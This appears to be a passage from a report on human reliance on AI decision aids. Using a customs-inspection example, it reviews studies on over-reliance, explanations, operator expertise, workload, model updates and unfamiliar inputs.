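Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that the usual definition of over-reliance, accepting an AI's wrong answers, mixes two problems. Inspectors may side with the system too often or too rarely, or they may side with it about as often as they should but on the wrong containers.

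They define a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person chooses the AI's answer. The selective inspector accepts 12 right recommendations and 2 wrong ones, which makes 14 out of 26, or 54 per cent. Guo and colleagues then compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and knows what it implies about who is likely to be right. The calculation needs four scores:

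- The baseline is the better of always following the AI and never following it, which is 90 at the port.
- The benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's score. If the available information were enough to settle every disagreement correctly, it would be 98, because both parties are wrong about the other two containers.
- The constrained benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's score when limited to the person's own reliance level.
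- The actual score is 90 for both inspectors.

The losses are then:

Reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) / (benchmark − baseline)

Discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − actual score) / (benchmark − baseline)

An ideal decision-maker who had to side with the system in all 26 disagreements would score 90, so the inspector who always follows has a reliance loss of 8/8, or 1, and a discrimination loss of 0. An ideal decision-maker who had to side with the system in only 14 disagreements would pick 14 of the 18 in which the system is right and score 72 + 14 + 8 = 94. The selective inspector's reliance loss and discrimination loss are both 4/8.

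The inspector who always follows the system has a discrimination loss of zero but may still be unable to tell good recommendations from bad, because accepting everything requires no choice. The selective inspector follows the system in 14 disagreements, fewer than the ideal 18, and is wrong to do so in two of them. Telling this inspector how accurate the system is might lead them to follow it more often. Reducing the mistakes requires better information about individual containers, or more careful use of it.

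The benchmark of 98 is a high estimate of what an inspector could achieve, because it assumes the inspector can tell when the system is wrong. If the system's errors looked exactly like its successes, the best possible score would be 90, which an inspector would get by always following the system. A port that held this inspector to a benchmark of 98 would be blaming them for not using information that nobody had. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) makes the related point that the ideal decision-maker is a standard for comparison, not a description of how people think.

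Guo and colleagues reanalysed the law questions from Bansal's experiment and found that people followed the AI somewhat too often, but that this lowered their performance only a little. Most of their lost performance came from following it on the wrong questions, so training people to be more sceptical in general would not have addressed the main problem. Explanations did not significantly reduce either kind of loss. The main calculation treats the outcome of every case as knowable, which exaggerates what an ideal decision-maker could achieve, but a more cautious version led to the same conclusions.

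Guo, Ustun and Hullman apply the same approach to explanations. A program computes an explanation from the input and the AI's output, so the explanation adds no information to them. An ideal decision-maker with the full manifest and the recommendation would gain nothing from it. Explanations can only help real people notice or use information they already have, and researchers can estimate how much this could improve decisions before running an experiment. For the beer and book reviews, the potential improvement was almost zero because people had already used most of the information in the explanations. The measured effects on accuracy ranged from a loss of two percentage points to a gain of one.

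### Whether good decisions are evidence of understanding

On the fake hotel reviews, by contrast, Guo, Ustun and Hullman found that highlighting the words that mattered to the AI raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points. Highlighting random words, which can't teach anyone how the AI works, raised it by 7. People accepted the AI's answers more often when they saw highlights, and the AI was far better at the task than they were. Good decisions alone are therefore weak evidence that people understand an AI, as the inspector who always follows the AI's advice also shows.

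A high holding rate is stronger evidence, but it may reflect knowledge of the cargo rather than understanding of the system. A customs inspector who sees a broken seal can overrule a "pass" without knowing how the system reached it. Similarly, in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments, the people who could not see the apartment model's workings were the best at correcting its worst mistake. Knowing the cargo may be enough on an ordinary day, but the inspector might miss the system's mistakes if it began to fail in new ways.

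Decisions reveal even less when the inspector and the system agree, as they do on 74 of the 100 containers. Earlier research cited in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) suggests that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. An inspector might approve a harmless container that the system passed only because it recognised the shipper, and the record would show that both decided correctly.

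People can also make bad decisions with a system they understand. An inspector may know when the system is unreliable but have no time to open the container. *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI)* (2022) therefore recommends measuring people's knowledge of the system as well as their performance with it. It borrows a method from aviation research that compares what a person believes about a situation with the facts. The questions cover what the system did, why it did it, and what it would do next or in a similar case. An examiner at the port could ask an inspector what the system recommended for container 47, which details led to that recommendation, and whether a matching weight would have changed it.

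The port could also choose test containers that distinguish inspectors' knowledge of the system from their knowledge of cargo. Suppose inspectors learn in training that the system often misjudges refrigerated containers from one shipping line. The test could include ordinary-looking refrigerated containers from that line and from others, all with intact seals and plausible manifests. An inspector who rechecks the system's "pass" recommendations mainly for that line is using knowledge of the system, because the containers themselves give no reason for doubt.

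## How results change with the operator's expertise, workload and expectations

Two inspectors can get very different scores on the same test with the same system, as participants did in Baer and colleagues' experiment. Holland Michel was unsure how to quantify a person's overall capacity for understanding, but researchers can measure parts of it. They can test what a person knows, control how long the person has to decide, and check whether the person would make the same decision twice.

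### Readable rules that people still misjudge

People can misjudge a system even when nothing about it is hidden. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested people on rules in signal temporal logic, a notation for stating what must happen and when. A rule might require a robot to stay off certain squares throughout a game and reach a flag within 20 steps. Researchers in formal methods, the use of mathematical logic to specify and check systems, often call such rules interpretable. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers that made this claim, but none had tested it on people other than the authors.

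In the experiment, 62 adults checked rules for one team in a game of capture the flag. After some practice with feedback, each person judged 30 cases by choosing one of three answers: every plan that follows the rules wins, no plan can follow the rules, or some plan that follows the rules loses. They earned a fixed payment plus 67 cents for each correct answer.

Mean accuracy was 45 per cent (standard deviation 20 points), compared with 33 per cent for random guessing. But the rules guaranteed a win in half of the cases, so someone who always gave that answer would have scored about 50 per cent, more than the average participant.

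| Factor | Relation to accuracy |
|---|---|
| Familiarity with formal methods | Higher accuracy (correlation 0.28) |
| Level of education | Significant in the main analysis, but not in a follow-up test |
| Format (formula, English text or decision tree) | No significant effect |
| Complexity of the rules | No significant effect |
| Whether the rules guaranteed a win | Mostly right when they did, mostly wrong when they allowed a loss |

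Participants preferred the English text, although it did not make them more accurate. The result on complexity covers only fairly short rules, with 17 to 49 symbols.

People tended to approve rules whether or not the rules were sound. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants stopped looking once they had found one winning plan. An inspector could make the same mistake with the rule "search every container whose weight doesn't match its cargo" by thinking of a smuggler the rule would catch and not looking for one who makes the weight match.

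Familiarity with formal methods accounted for only about 8 per cent of the variation in how participants ranked, and just 13 of the 62 counted as familiar. These 13 were about equally confident when right and when wrong. The other participants were slightly more confident when right, but the difference was too small to be useful. A port that relied on its experts to say when they were unsure might get little warning of their mistakes.

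### Expertise in AI

Formal methods experts seldom check rules by hand, so the test may have been unfamiliar even to them. Data scientists, by contrast, are the intended users of many explanation tools. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave data scientists one of two popular tools that chart how much each feature contributes to a model's output. The model used census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year.

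The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they changed the age of 10 per cent of the high earners to 38, which made the model's predictions jump at that age. Of the 11 data scientists they observed, only four noticed the problem. Another saw the jump on the chart, could not explain it, and decided that it "makes sense". On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

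Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. Every chart had an axis showing a score, and at most 5.6 per cent of participants could accurately describe what the score meant. About half misunderstood it completely. Some participants saw charts with the labels rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. They had less confidence in the model than people who saw the correct charts, but were not significantly less willing to deploy it.

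People with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model. But years of experience would be a poor substitute for a test. One participant with two months' experience worried about the jump in the late thirties, while another with four years' experience saw no red flags in the rearranged charts. Kaur (2024) cites several studies that found misuse of such tools among both machine learning practitioners and lay users.

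Expertise can also change what people read into an explanation. In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) showed videos of three robots to 96 students on an AI course and 83 online workers with no knowledge of AI or programming. The robots made identical moves while fetching supplies across a field of rolling boulders. One gave reasons for its moves in English, another only announced each move, and the third displayed unlabelled numbers. The numbers were the system's estimates of how good each possible move was, but nobody told the participants this.

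The robot that gave reasons ranked highest overall. The AI students ranked the robot that gave numbers as more intelligent but less understandable than the one that announced its moves. The online workers did not clearly rank either of those two as more intelligent. Ehsan and colleagues conclude that both groups had unwarranted faith in numbers, the students more than the online workers. The rankings measure people's impressions, not their ability to predict the robots. Still, engineers could easily choose badly if they pick an explanation for port inspectors because it looks informative to other engineers.

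General experience with AI may affect how much people rely on it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. In most rounds, they then received advice described as coming from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

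Horowitz and Kahn combined each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one index. The estimated chance that a person would change their answer after AI advice was 20 per cent at the bottom of the index, 25 per cent in the middle and 16 per cent at the top. Their explanation is that people with a little knowledge are the most prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely on automation more than it deserves.

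However, these figures count changed answers, not mistakes. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random, so a change could correct an error or introduce one. The results at the top of the index also come from few people, since only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly.

### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

An operator's response can depend on where they think a recommendation comes from. Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013), in *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*, recorded how 16 professional air traffic controllers kept aircraft on converging paths apart. The researchers later disguised the traffic so that the controllers would not recognise it, and presented each controller's own solution as automated advice. Controllers accepted this advice more often than advice that did not match their approach, and responded to it faster,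 but they still rejected their own solutions 25 per cent of the time.

*An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2015) tested whether prejudice against machines and two other factors could explain acceptance of automation among 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees.

One possibility was that controllers don't always solve the same conflict in the same way. All 14 faced one conflict four times, among other traffic scenarios. Their consistency depended on how the researchers defined the same solution. One definition was based on whether the first aircraft a controller redirected passed in front of the other or behind it. The researchers classed 11 controllers as consistent by this definition, while the other three sent the aircraft in front twice and behind twice. Ten controllers solved the conflict the same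 way in all four attempts by at least one of the researchers' four definitions, and the other four did so in three attempts.

To test for prejudice, the researchers told five experienced controllers that some advice came from a colleague and some from automation. The controllers accepted 19 of 20 recommendations, so acceptance could hardly differ between the two sources. Some said they had accepted advice they disagreed with. In a questionnaire, the controllers rated the supposedly human advice as somewhat safer and more like their own.

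The third explanation was that controllers could not see the reason for the advice. The nine trainees used two displays, one of which showed more of the available solutions at once. They said this display made the advice easier to understand, but they accepted advice equally often with both.

These results don't establish why the original controllers rejected their own solutions, but inconsistency alone could explain it. A controller who solves the same conflict differently one time in four might reject a quarter of the replays without any prejudice against automation. The port could check for this before testing its inspectors' attitudes. Suppose an inspector judges 100 containers twice, a month apart and without advice, and changes 15 decisions. If the inspector later rejects 15 of 100 replays of their own decisions, that is no evidence of prejudice, but if they reject 25, the extra ten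 may be related to where they think the advice came from.

A later experiment shows how hard it is to establish what a controller prefers. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues (2022) had 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden solve 36 conflicts each. Several weeks later, the controllers received advice based on their own earlier solutions, on the group's solutions, or on optimisation that ignored preferences. In one scenario, the Italian controllers rated the optimised advice as more like their own approach than the personal advice. Each personal profile relied on only six solutions to a conflict, and most controllers had varied their solutions.

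The researchers also varied how much information the screen showed about the advice. The simplest version showed only the proposed heading, and the fullest added a diagram and text stating how far apart the system aimed to keep the aircraft. Overall, the extra information had no significant effect on how controllers responded, and in some cases they responded less favourably. Controllers who preferred a separation close to the system's generally responded as well or better with more information, while the others tended to respond worse.

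The extra information apparently helped some controllers see that they disagreed with the system. If so, it improved their understanding while making them less likely to accept the advice. A researcher who measured only acceptance would have counted this as a failure.

### Situation awareness

Preferences and expertise change slowly, but an operator can lose track of what is happening within seconds. Psychologists call a person's grasp of what is happening "situation awareness". A widely used definition by Mica Endsley, an engineer who developed the idea in aviation research, divides it into perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen next.

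Researchers often measure it with a freeze-probe test:

1. The operator works in a simulator.
2. At a moment the operator cannot predict, the researcher stops the simulation and blanks the screens.
3. The operator answers questions about the situation, covering perception, comprehension and projection.
4. The researcher compares the answers with the simulator's record, then restarts the simulation.

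At a simulated port, the researcher might pause the simulation after 40 containers and ask the inspector which container is next, whether its recommendation fits the manifest, and whether the queue will clear before the shift ends. The answers are right or wrong, so the score doesn't depend on how aware the inspector feels. However, the questions interrupt the work and rely partly on memory. An inspector who knows where to find a figure on the screen may perform well without remembering it. The port also could not blank the screens during real inspections.

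The SAFE-AI framework applies such questions to the AI system itself. The distinction matters because an inspector can understand the quay well but the system poorly, or the reverse.

The US Army Research Laboratory used Endsley's three levels to design displays for people who supervise robots. In Jessie Chen and colleagues' model, the first level of information covers an automated agent's current actions and plans. The second adds its reasoning, and the third adds the outcomes it predicts and the uncertainty of those predictions.

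In an experiment published in 2016 by Joseph Mercado and co-workers, participants acted as operators commanding several unmanned vehicles. An agent recommended two plans for each mission, and its first choice was wrong in three missions out of eight. Participants made better choices when they saw more levels of information, and neither their workload nor their response time increased measurably.

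Julia Wright and colleagues at the same laboratory found a limit to this benefit. Their participants guided a convoy with a route-planning agent that was right about two-thirds of the time. Seeing the agent's reasoning made participants less likely to accept bad suggestions, but adding more detail made them more likely to accept bad suggestions again. Designers therefore can't assume that the amount of information that helps with one task will help with another. A freeze-probe test could show whether operators miss the extra detail or notice it and misread it.

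### Time pressure and workload

Researchers usually measure workload by asking people to rate it. NASA's Task Load Index, a common questionnaire, covers mental and physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well people think they performed. Kaur and colleagues used it in their survey of data scientists. People who used one of the two charting tools reported a lower workload and read the charts more accurately than those who used the other. Workload therefore depends partly on the interface, so a port cannot measure it once for each inspector and treat it as fixed.

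In the 2022 study of controllers, the type of advice had a significant effect on workload ratings in only one of four comparisons. We can learn little about workload from this result, because the controllers were under little pressure. Each run contained a single conflict, an automated system handled the routine traffic, and the simulation paused while the controllers rated the advice.

The effect of time pressure is hard to isolate. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answer after AI advice in the harder rounds. Difficulty depended on both the time limit, which was 10 or 7 seconds, and how much of the aircraft was hidden. The harder rounds also always came last, when participants may have been tired. The result therefore cannot show whether people relied more on the advice because they saw less of the aircraft, which could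 be sensible, or only because they had less time, which is more worrying.

The port could separate these effects by testing complete and incomplete manifests, each with a long and a short time limit, and calculating the switching and holding rates for all four combinations. In the earlier example, only eight of 100 containers counted towards the holding rate, so getting even that rough an estimate for each combination would take about 400 containers in total.

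### Training and selection

If all inspectors had similar abilities, the port could measure more precisely how understandable the system is. Armies and air traffic services already choose their operators carefully and train them to common standards.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the aircraft experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier nine-country survey who were also young and had attended university. When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets changed their answer to match it in an estimated 8 per cent of trials, against 18 per cent for the others. These figures cover only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

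Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training probably helped, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. West Point selects its cadets, and they differed from the public in other ways besides training. They identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly during practice, compared with 52 per cent for the public. They also took the test three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar. The estimates adjust for practice scores, AI background and attitudes to AI, but none of these predicted who would follow wrong advice. To isolate the effect of training, researchers would need to test similar recruits before and after training, alongside a group that had not yet been trained.

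The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing as when told that testing was still under way. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust. However, the researchers used the same mix of right and wrong advice with both descriptions, so the supposedly well-tested adviser was no more accurate. The cadets responded sensibly to what they were told, but inspectors might respond the same way if a port overstated its system's test results.

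The study reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. Judging by the number of trials, this figure includes cases in which the person had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. It therefore does not show how often either group rejected advice that would have corrected a mistake, or whether training reduces excessive distrust.

Even thoroughly trained operators can make different decisions. In the 2015 experiment, the experienced controllers were more consistent than the trainees, but they disagreed about whether to send one aircraft in front of the other or behind it. Siu and colleagues cite earlier research in which years of experience with formal methods predicted accuracy better than type of training did. A certificate from a short course may therefore be a poor predictor of how well an inspector will judge a system.

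A more uniform group would still make measurement easier. If inspectors' scores varied as much as those in the temporal logic study, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average score of 25 inspectors would have a margin of error of about 8 points. Halving that margin would require about 100 inspectors, or the same 25 inspectors if training and selection halved the spread of scores. The result would apply only to inspectors with similar training, and the port would have to repeat the test when it changed how it recruited or trained them.

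## How results change with the environment, in experiments and in real use

A test of well-trained inspectors measures how they perform with the port's current cargo, software and smugglers. An inspector's mental model can become outdated when exporters change what they ship, suppliers update the software, or smugglers learn which containers get through.

### The port after a change in cargo

Suppose a new trade route brings in cargo unlike anything in the system's training data. The system is now right on only 60 of 100 containers, while the inspector working alone is still right on 80. The inspector who always follows the system goes on doing so. The selective inspector keeps the earlier rates, switching to the system's right answer two times in three and holding on to a right answer three times in four. If the system's errors are unrelated to the inspector's, as they were in the earlier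 test, the results are:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Both right at first | 72 | 48 |
| Only the system right | 18 | 12 |
| Only the inspector right | 8 | 32 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 8 |
| Final score, always follows | 90 | 60 |
| Final score, selective | 90 | 80 |
| Final score, inspector working alone | 80 | 80 |

The two inspectors tied before the change but are now 20 containers apart. The selective inspector still gains nothing from the system, because the eight corrections they accept only offset the eight right answers they give up.

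The selective inspector's rates may also change. The port estimated the holding rate from only eight containers, and the new errors may look different. If they are harder to spot and the holding rate falls to one half, the inspector gets 72 right, fewer than without the system. Smugglers could also do damage by choosing loads that fool both the inspector and the system. If all 20 of the inspector's own mistakes were on containers that the system also got wrong, the inspector would make 75 right decisions at the original rates.

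An inspector who decides before looking at the recommendation has one warning sign, which is that disagreements with the system rise from 26 to 44 in every 100. An inspector who always follows the recommendation would miss this. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) found that people's trust responds to both the accuracy they observe and the accuracy they are told about. But inspectors at the port see little of the system's accuracy, because nobody opens most of the containers marked "pass".

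The port could open 30 containers a week at random, whatever the system recommended, and raise an alarm if the system was wrong about seven or more. This check would detect a fall to 60 per cent accuracy about 98 per cent of the time, and would give a false alarm in about 3 per cent of ordinary weeks. The inspectors would then know the system had got worse, but would still have to learn where the new errors were.

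### Which errors people can learn

How quickly operators learn depends on the pattern of the AI's errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studied this with an assembly-line game. In each round a player saw a box, and an AI called Marvin classified it as defective or not. Accepting Marvin's answer earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. The player could instead press "compute", which gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting therefore made money on average only when Marvin had a better than 80 per cent chance of being right.

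The researchers decided at random which boxes were defective, so players could not learn to judge the boxes themselves. The only thing they could learn was when Marvin made mistakes, so the game separates knowledge of the system from knowledge of the task.

One player worked with a version of Marvin that was wrong about every small circle. After some costly mistakes, the player stopped accepting its answers on small red circles. An error on a small blue circle then surprised the player, who eventually worked out that colour didn't matter. This took about 45 rounds, with a rule that had two conditions and boxes that had three visible features.

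Players scored lower when Marvin's errors followed two such rules instead of one, and generally when the boxes had more visible features. How consistently the errors followed the rule also mattered. In versions where Marvin made errors only on boxes that fitted the rule, the share of players making the better choice rose towards 100 per cent over time, even when Marvin was wrong about only 70 per cent of those boxes. In another version, where Marvin was wrong about 85 per cent of the boxes that fitted the rule and 15 per cent of those that didn't, the share stayed close to 50 per cent.

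The payments may explain part of that last result. When Marvin was wrong about 15 per cent of the boxes outside the rule, accepting its answer on those boxes earned an average of 1 cent, compared with 4 cents when it made no errors there. A player who had worked out the rule might still have pressed "compute" to avoid the risk of losing 16 cents. The results may also overstate how well ordinary users would do, because the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of the 25 workers they hired for each version.

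Two systems with the same accuracy can therefore differ in how well the port's inspectors learn to work with them. An inspector could learn that a system misjudges refrigerated containers from one shipping line, but would struggle with a system whose errors also occur among all the other containers. Bansal and colleagues recommend weighing the simplicity and regularity of a model's errors against its accuracy when choosing between models.

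People who know a system's weaknesses can sometimes prevent the situations that trigger them. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a study in which participants played a battle game with an AI that the researchers had rigged to fail in particular situations. One version stopped attacking if an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of Marines. A participant who understood this could lure enemies out of that quarter. An inspector who knows that the port's system fails when a manifest lacks a weight could weigh the container and enter the figure before asking for a recommendation.

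In both games, the researchers designed the errors. Real systems may fail in ways that no short rule describes. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI errors.

### Updates that make the system better and the team worse

Once people have learned a system's errors, an update can make that knowledge harmful. Suppose a port's system gets ten of 100 containers wrong, and an experienced inspector has learned to recognise all ten. The inspector opens those ten and follows the system on the rest, getting all 100 right. An update then corrects eight of the ten errors but introduces five new ones, so the system's accuracy rises from 90 to 93. The inspector still opens the same ten containers, but now gets only 95 right because they accept the five new errors.

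Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, tested this with the assembly-line game. After 75 of 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80 to 85 per cent. For some players the update only removed errors, so a Marvin that had been wrong about all blue squares might now be wrong only about small ones. For others, it also introduced errors on boxes Marvin used to get right.

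Players whose update introduced new errors did worse than players who had no update at all, even though their Marvin was more accurate. Players whose update only removed errors did better. Performance settled again as players learned the new pattern, so a single bad update may do only temporary harm. But if a supplier updated the port's system every few weeks, the inspectors might never catch up.

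The researchers propose a score for how well an update preserves what used to work:

Compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version gets right

The port's update has a compatibility score of 85/90, or 0.94. To see what ordinary retraining does, Bansal and colleagues trained models on 200 examples and then trained replacements on 5,000. They used two common methods on each of three tasks: predicting reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans. The replacements performed better in all six comparisons, but their compatibility ranged from 0.76 down to 0.40. At 0.40, the new model gets wrong about 60 per cent of the cases that the old one got right.

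Developers can train for compatibility by penalising new errors more heavily:

Training loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on the cases that the old version got right

A larger λ makes the new version more compatible. In the tests, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility could require a larger loss. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends the method by tailoring the update to each user.

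Tailoring makes sense because a new error does harm only where the person trusts the system. If an update introduces five errors among containers that inspectors always open anyway, its compatibility score falls but nobody makes a worse decision. The same number of errors among containers that inspectors always clear on the system's recommendation would lower the score equally but do much more damage. The port can calculate the score from its archive, but to tell these two updates apart, it must also find out where its inspectors trust the system.

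### Unfamiliar inputs

A system's errors can also change without an update, when new cases differ from its training data. Researchers often miss this because they split a single dataset at random, train the AI on one part and test people with the other. The test cases then resemble the training cases, which favours the AI.

In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) deliberately included test cases that differed from the AI's training data. In one task, participants used criminal defendants' records to predict whether a defendant would break the terms of release before trial. In another, they used such records to predict whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. For both tasks, the researchers trained the AI only on defendants in their mid-twenties or older and tested it on younger ones as well. The third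 task was to identify a person's profession from a biography, with an AI trained only on longer biographies.

Each task had 1,296 online participants, split into six groups that received different kinds of help. Everyone judged ten familiar cases and ten unfamiliar ones. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when people and the AI worked separately.

| | People, familiar cases | AI, familiar cases | People, unfamiliar cases | AI, unfamiliar cases |
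|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking the terms of release | 60.9 | 68.4 | 55.9 | 55.0 |
| Reoffending | 60.0 | 65.5 | 54.5 | 56.1 |
| Profession | 63.5 | 84.1 | 68.4 | 76.6 |

On familiar cases, people with the AI's help did worse than the AI alone in every task. The gap was generally smaller on unfamiliar cases. In the two tasks about defendants, some groups did slightly better than the AI, but the differences could have been due to chance.

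Much of this apparent improvement comes from the AI getting worse. In the tasks about defendants, where guessing would have scored 50 per cent, people working alone also got worse by about five percentage points. These results show that the port example can be too optimistic in assuming that the inspector's own accuracy stays at 80 per cent when the cargo changes. But in the profession task, people working alone were more accurate on the unfamiliar biographies.

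Whether people became more sceptical of the AI on unfamiliar cases also varied between tasks. On these cases, they agreed with it less often when judging defendants, even when it was wrong, but more often when judging professions. A port whose inspectors became suitably cautious with one new type of cargo could not assume that they would do the same with the next.

Some participants could change a defendant's details, such as age, and see how the AI's prediction changed. This did not improve decisions, although one might expect it to reveal where the AI was unreliable. With this feature, participants judging defendants were more likely to find the AI's help useful, but they were also more likely to fixate on age and race, and they made more mistakes when they disagreed with the AI.

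Liu and colleagues chose the splits between familiar and unfamiliar cases to make the AI's accuracy fall as far as possible. Their results therefore show how people can respond to a large drop, but not how large a drop to expect in practice. The study also tested online workers rather than judges.

### Judging a language model from a few answers

The port's system does one job, so an unfamiliar case means a new kind of container. People can ask a general-purpose language model almost anything, and they have to guess which questions it can handle. An inspector who sees a model translate a Portuguese invoice correctly might assume it can also add up the weights.

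Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked participants to estimate how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. Participants then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 examples using questions from 79 tasks, including law, arithmetic and logic puzzles.

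For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. The researchers trained a small language model to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and it did so fairly well. Its predictions suggest that people change their estimates more often after a wrong answer (46 per cent of the time) than after a right one (32 per cent).

A more capable model can do worse than a less capable one if people misjudge what it can do. In an example from the paper, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who correctly limits the first model to arithmetic gets no errors, but a user who concludes that the second can do all mathematics will get wrong answers in single-variable calculus.

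To compare real models, the researchers scored how well people's expectations matched the models' answers. With b for a person's estimate that the model will be right:

Score for a question = b if the model is right, or α × (1 − b) if it is wrong

They then divided the total by the highest possible total. A larger α gives more weight to wrong answers and represents a person who needs more confidence before using the model.

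| Confidence needed before use | 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, a small model | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| GPT-4, the largest model tested | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

Vafa and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored best of eight models when people needed only 50 per cent confidence, and worst when they needed 99 per cent. They conclude that large models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

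The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than for the general point. The difference at 99 per cent is only 0.013, and the scores use the small model's predictions of what people would believe, not the beliefs of people who had used GPT-4. The score at 99 per cent also depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the model on the questions it gets wrong, regardless of how many there are. A more capable model gets fewer questions wrong, so people could encounter fewer errors even if they doubted each one slightly less.

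GPT-4 is also several generations old, and the study covers what people infer from a single answer. Vafa and colleagues expect people's inferences to change as they get to know the models better and recommend repeating the measurements over time.

### Uncertainties that one number cannot convey

An obvious response to these changes is to display how uncertain each recommendation is. In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) on computer systems that support military decisions, Holland Michel examines the difficulties of doing this. All the sources of uncertainty in the report have equivalents at the port.

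| Source of uncertainty | Example at the port |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate data | A faulty scale recorded the wrong weight |
| Data that somebody has tampered with | A smuggler forged the manifest |
| Wrong settings | Staff set the system to favour speed before a holiday and forgot to change it back |
| A confusing interface | The "inspect" label is easy to confuse with the one for the next container |
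| Prediction | The container resembles ones that held contraband, but may not hold any |
| An incomplete model | The system has no information about broken seals |
| The user's condition | The inspector is at the end of a double shift |
| Inputs unlike the training data | A new scanner produces slightly different images |

The confidence figure on the inspector's screen mainly reflects uncertainty in the prediction. It can stay at 90 per cent when the manifest is a forgery, because the system treats the manifest as accurate. The ICRC report adds that different uncertainties need different measures. Uncertainty about an object's position, for example, has different units from uncertainty about its speed. Some kinds may be impossible to convey, such as the chance that something exists but doesn't appear in the data. When several kinds interact, they are even harder to express in one figure.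 People may also not notice their own tiredness or bias.

A single probability that the container holds contraband would be hard to calculate, because somebody would need to know how often smugglers forge manifests and how often scales fail, and smugglers will change their methods in response to inspections. In principle, that probability could take everything in the table into account and be enough for choosing between "inspect" and "pass". But the sources of uncertainty also call for different remedies. An inspector who suspects a forgery should open the container, while one who is exhausted should hand over to a colleague.

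Holland Michel's report cites a US Air Force targeting system as an example of how subtle differences in the way people collect data can be enough to cause errors. The system appeared to have a success rate of 90 per cent, but the true figure was nearer 25. Engineers can calculate robustness scores by altering a system's inputs, but these scores cover only the alterations they think to try.

The case is evidence about the system's technical predictability, but it doesn't show whether its users would have noticed the problem. If they had learned to rely on the system when it was right nine times in ten, they would have needed some sign that conditions had changed, and a confidence figure based on the old conditions would not have provided one.

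### Operators at work

Experiments can isolate one change at a time, but most participants are new to the task and lose only a few cents for a wrong answer. Studies of real workplaces include the experience, fatigue and consequences that experiments leave out. But workplaces seldom record what the operator would have decided without the advice, so researchers usually cannot calculate switching and holding rates.

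The records are also systematically incomplete. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people act on a wrong recommendation, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. Errors of omission often go unrecorded, as when a system wrongly recommends passing a container and nobody opens it.

Occasionally a fault in a tool creates something close to an experiment. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2020) studied staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. A computer tool gave them a risk score for each report, but it had miscalculated some of the information about families' earlier contact with child welfare services. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong.

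This is encouraging evidence that experienced people can resist bad advice in real work, but they had access to the correct information in the county's own records. *The State of AI Ethics Report* credits this access, and the freedom to use it, with helping them make better-informed decisions. They could overrule the tool without understanding it. If the tool had used the right history but given it the wrong weight, the records alone would not have exposed the error.

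Researchers can learn more about people's reasoning by watching them and asking questions. Lebovitz and colleagues did this with radiologists in three departments of a large US hospital in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022). The AI's results often differed from the radiologists' first judgements and came without reasons, which left the radiologists less certain. Only one department consistently took the results into account, and its radiologists had developed ways of questioning them and comparing them with their own reasoning.

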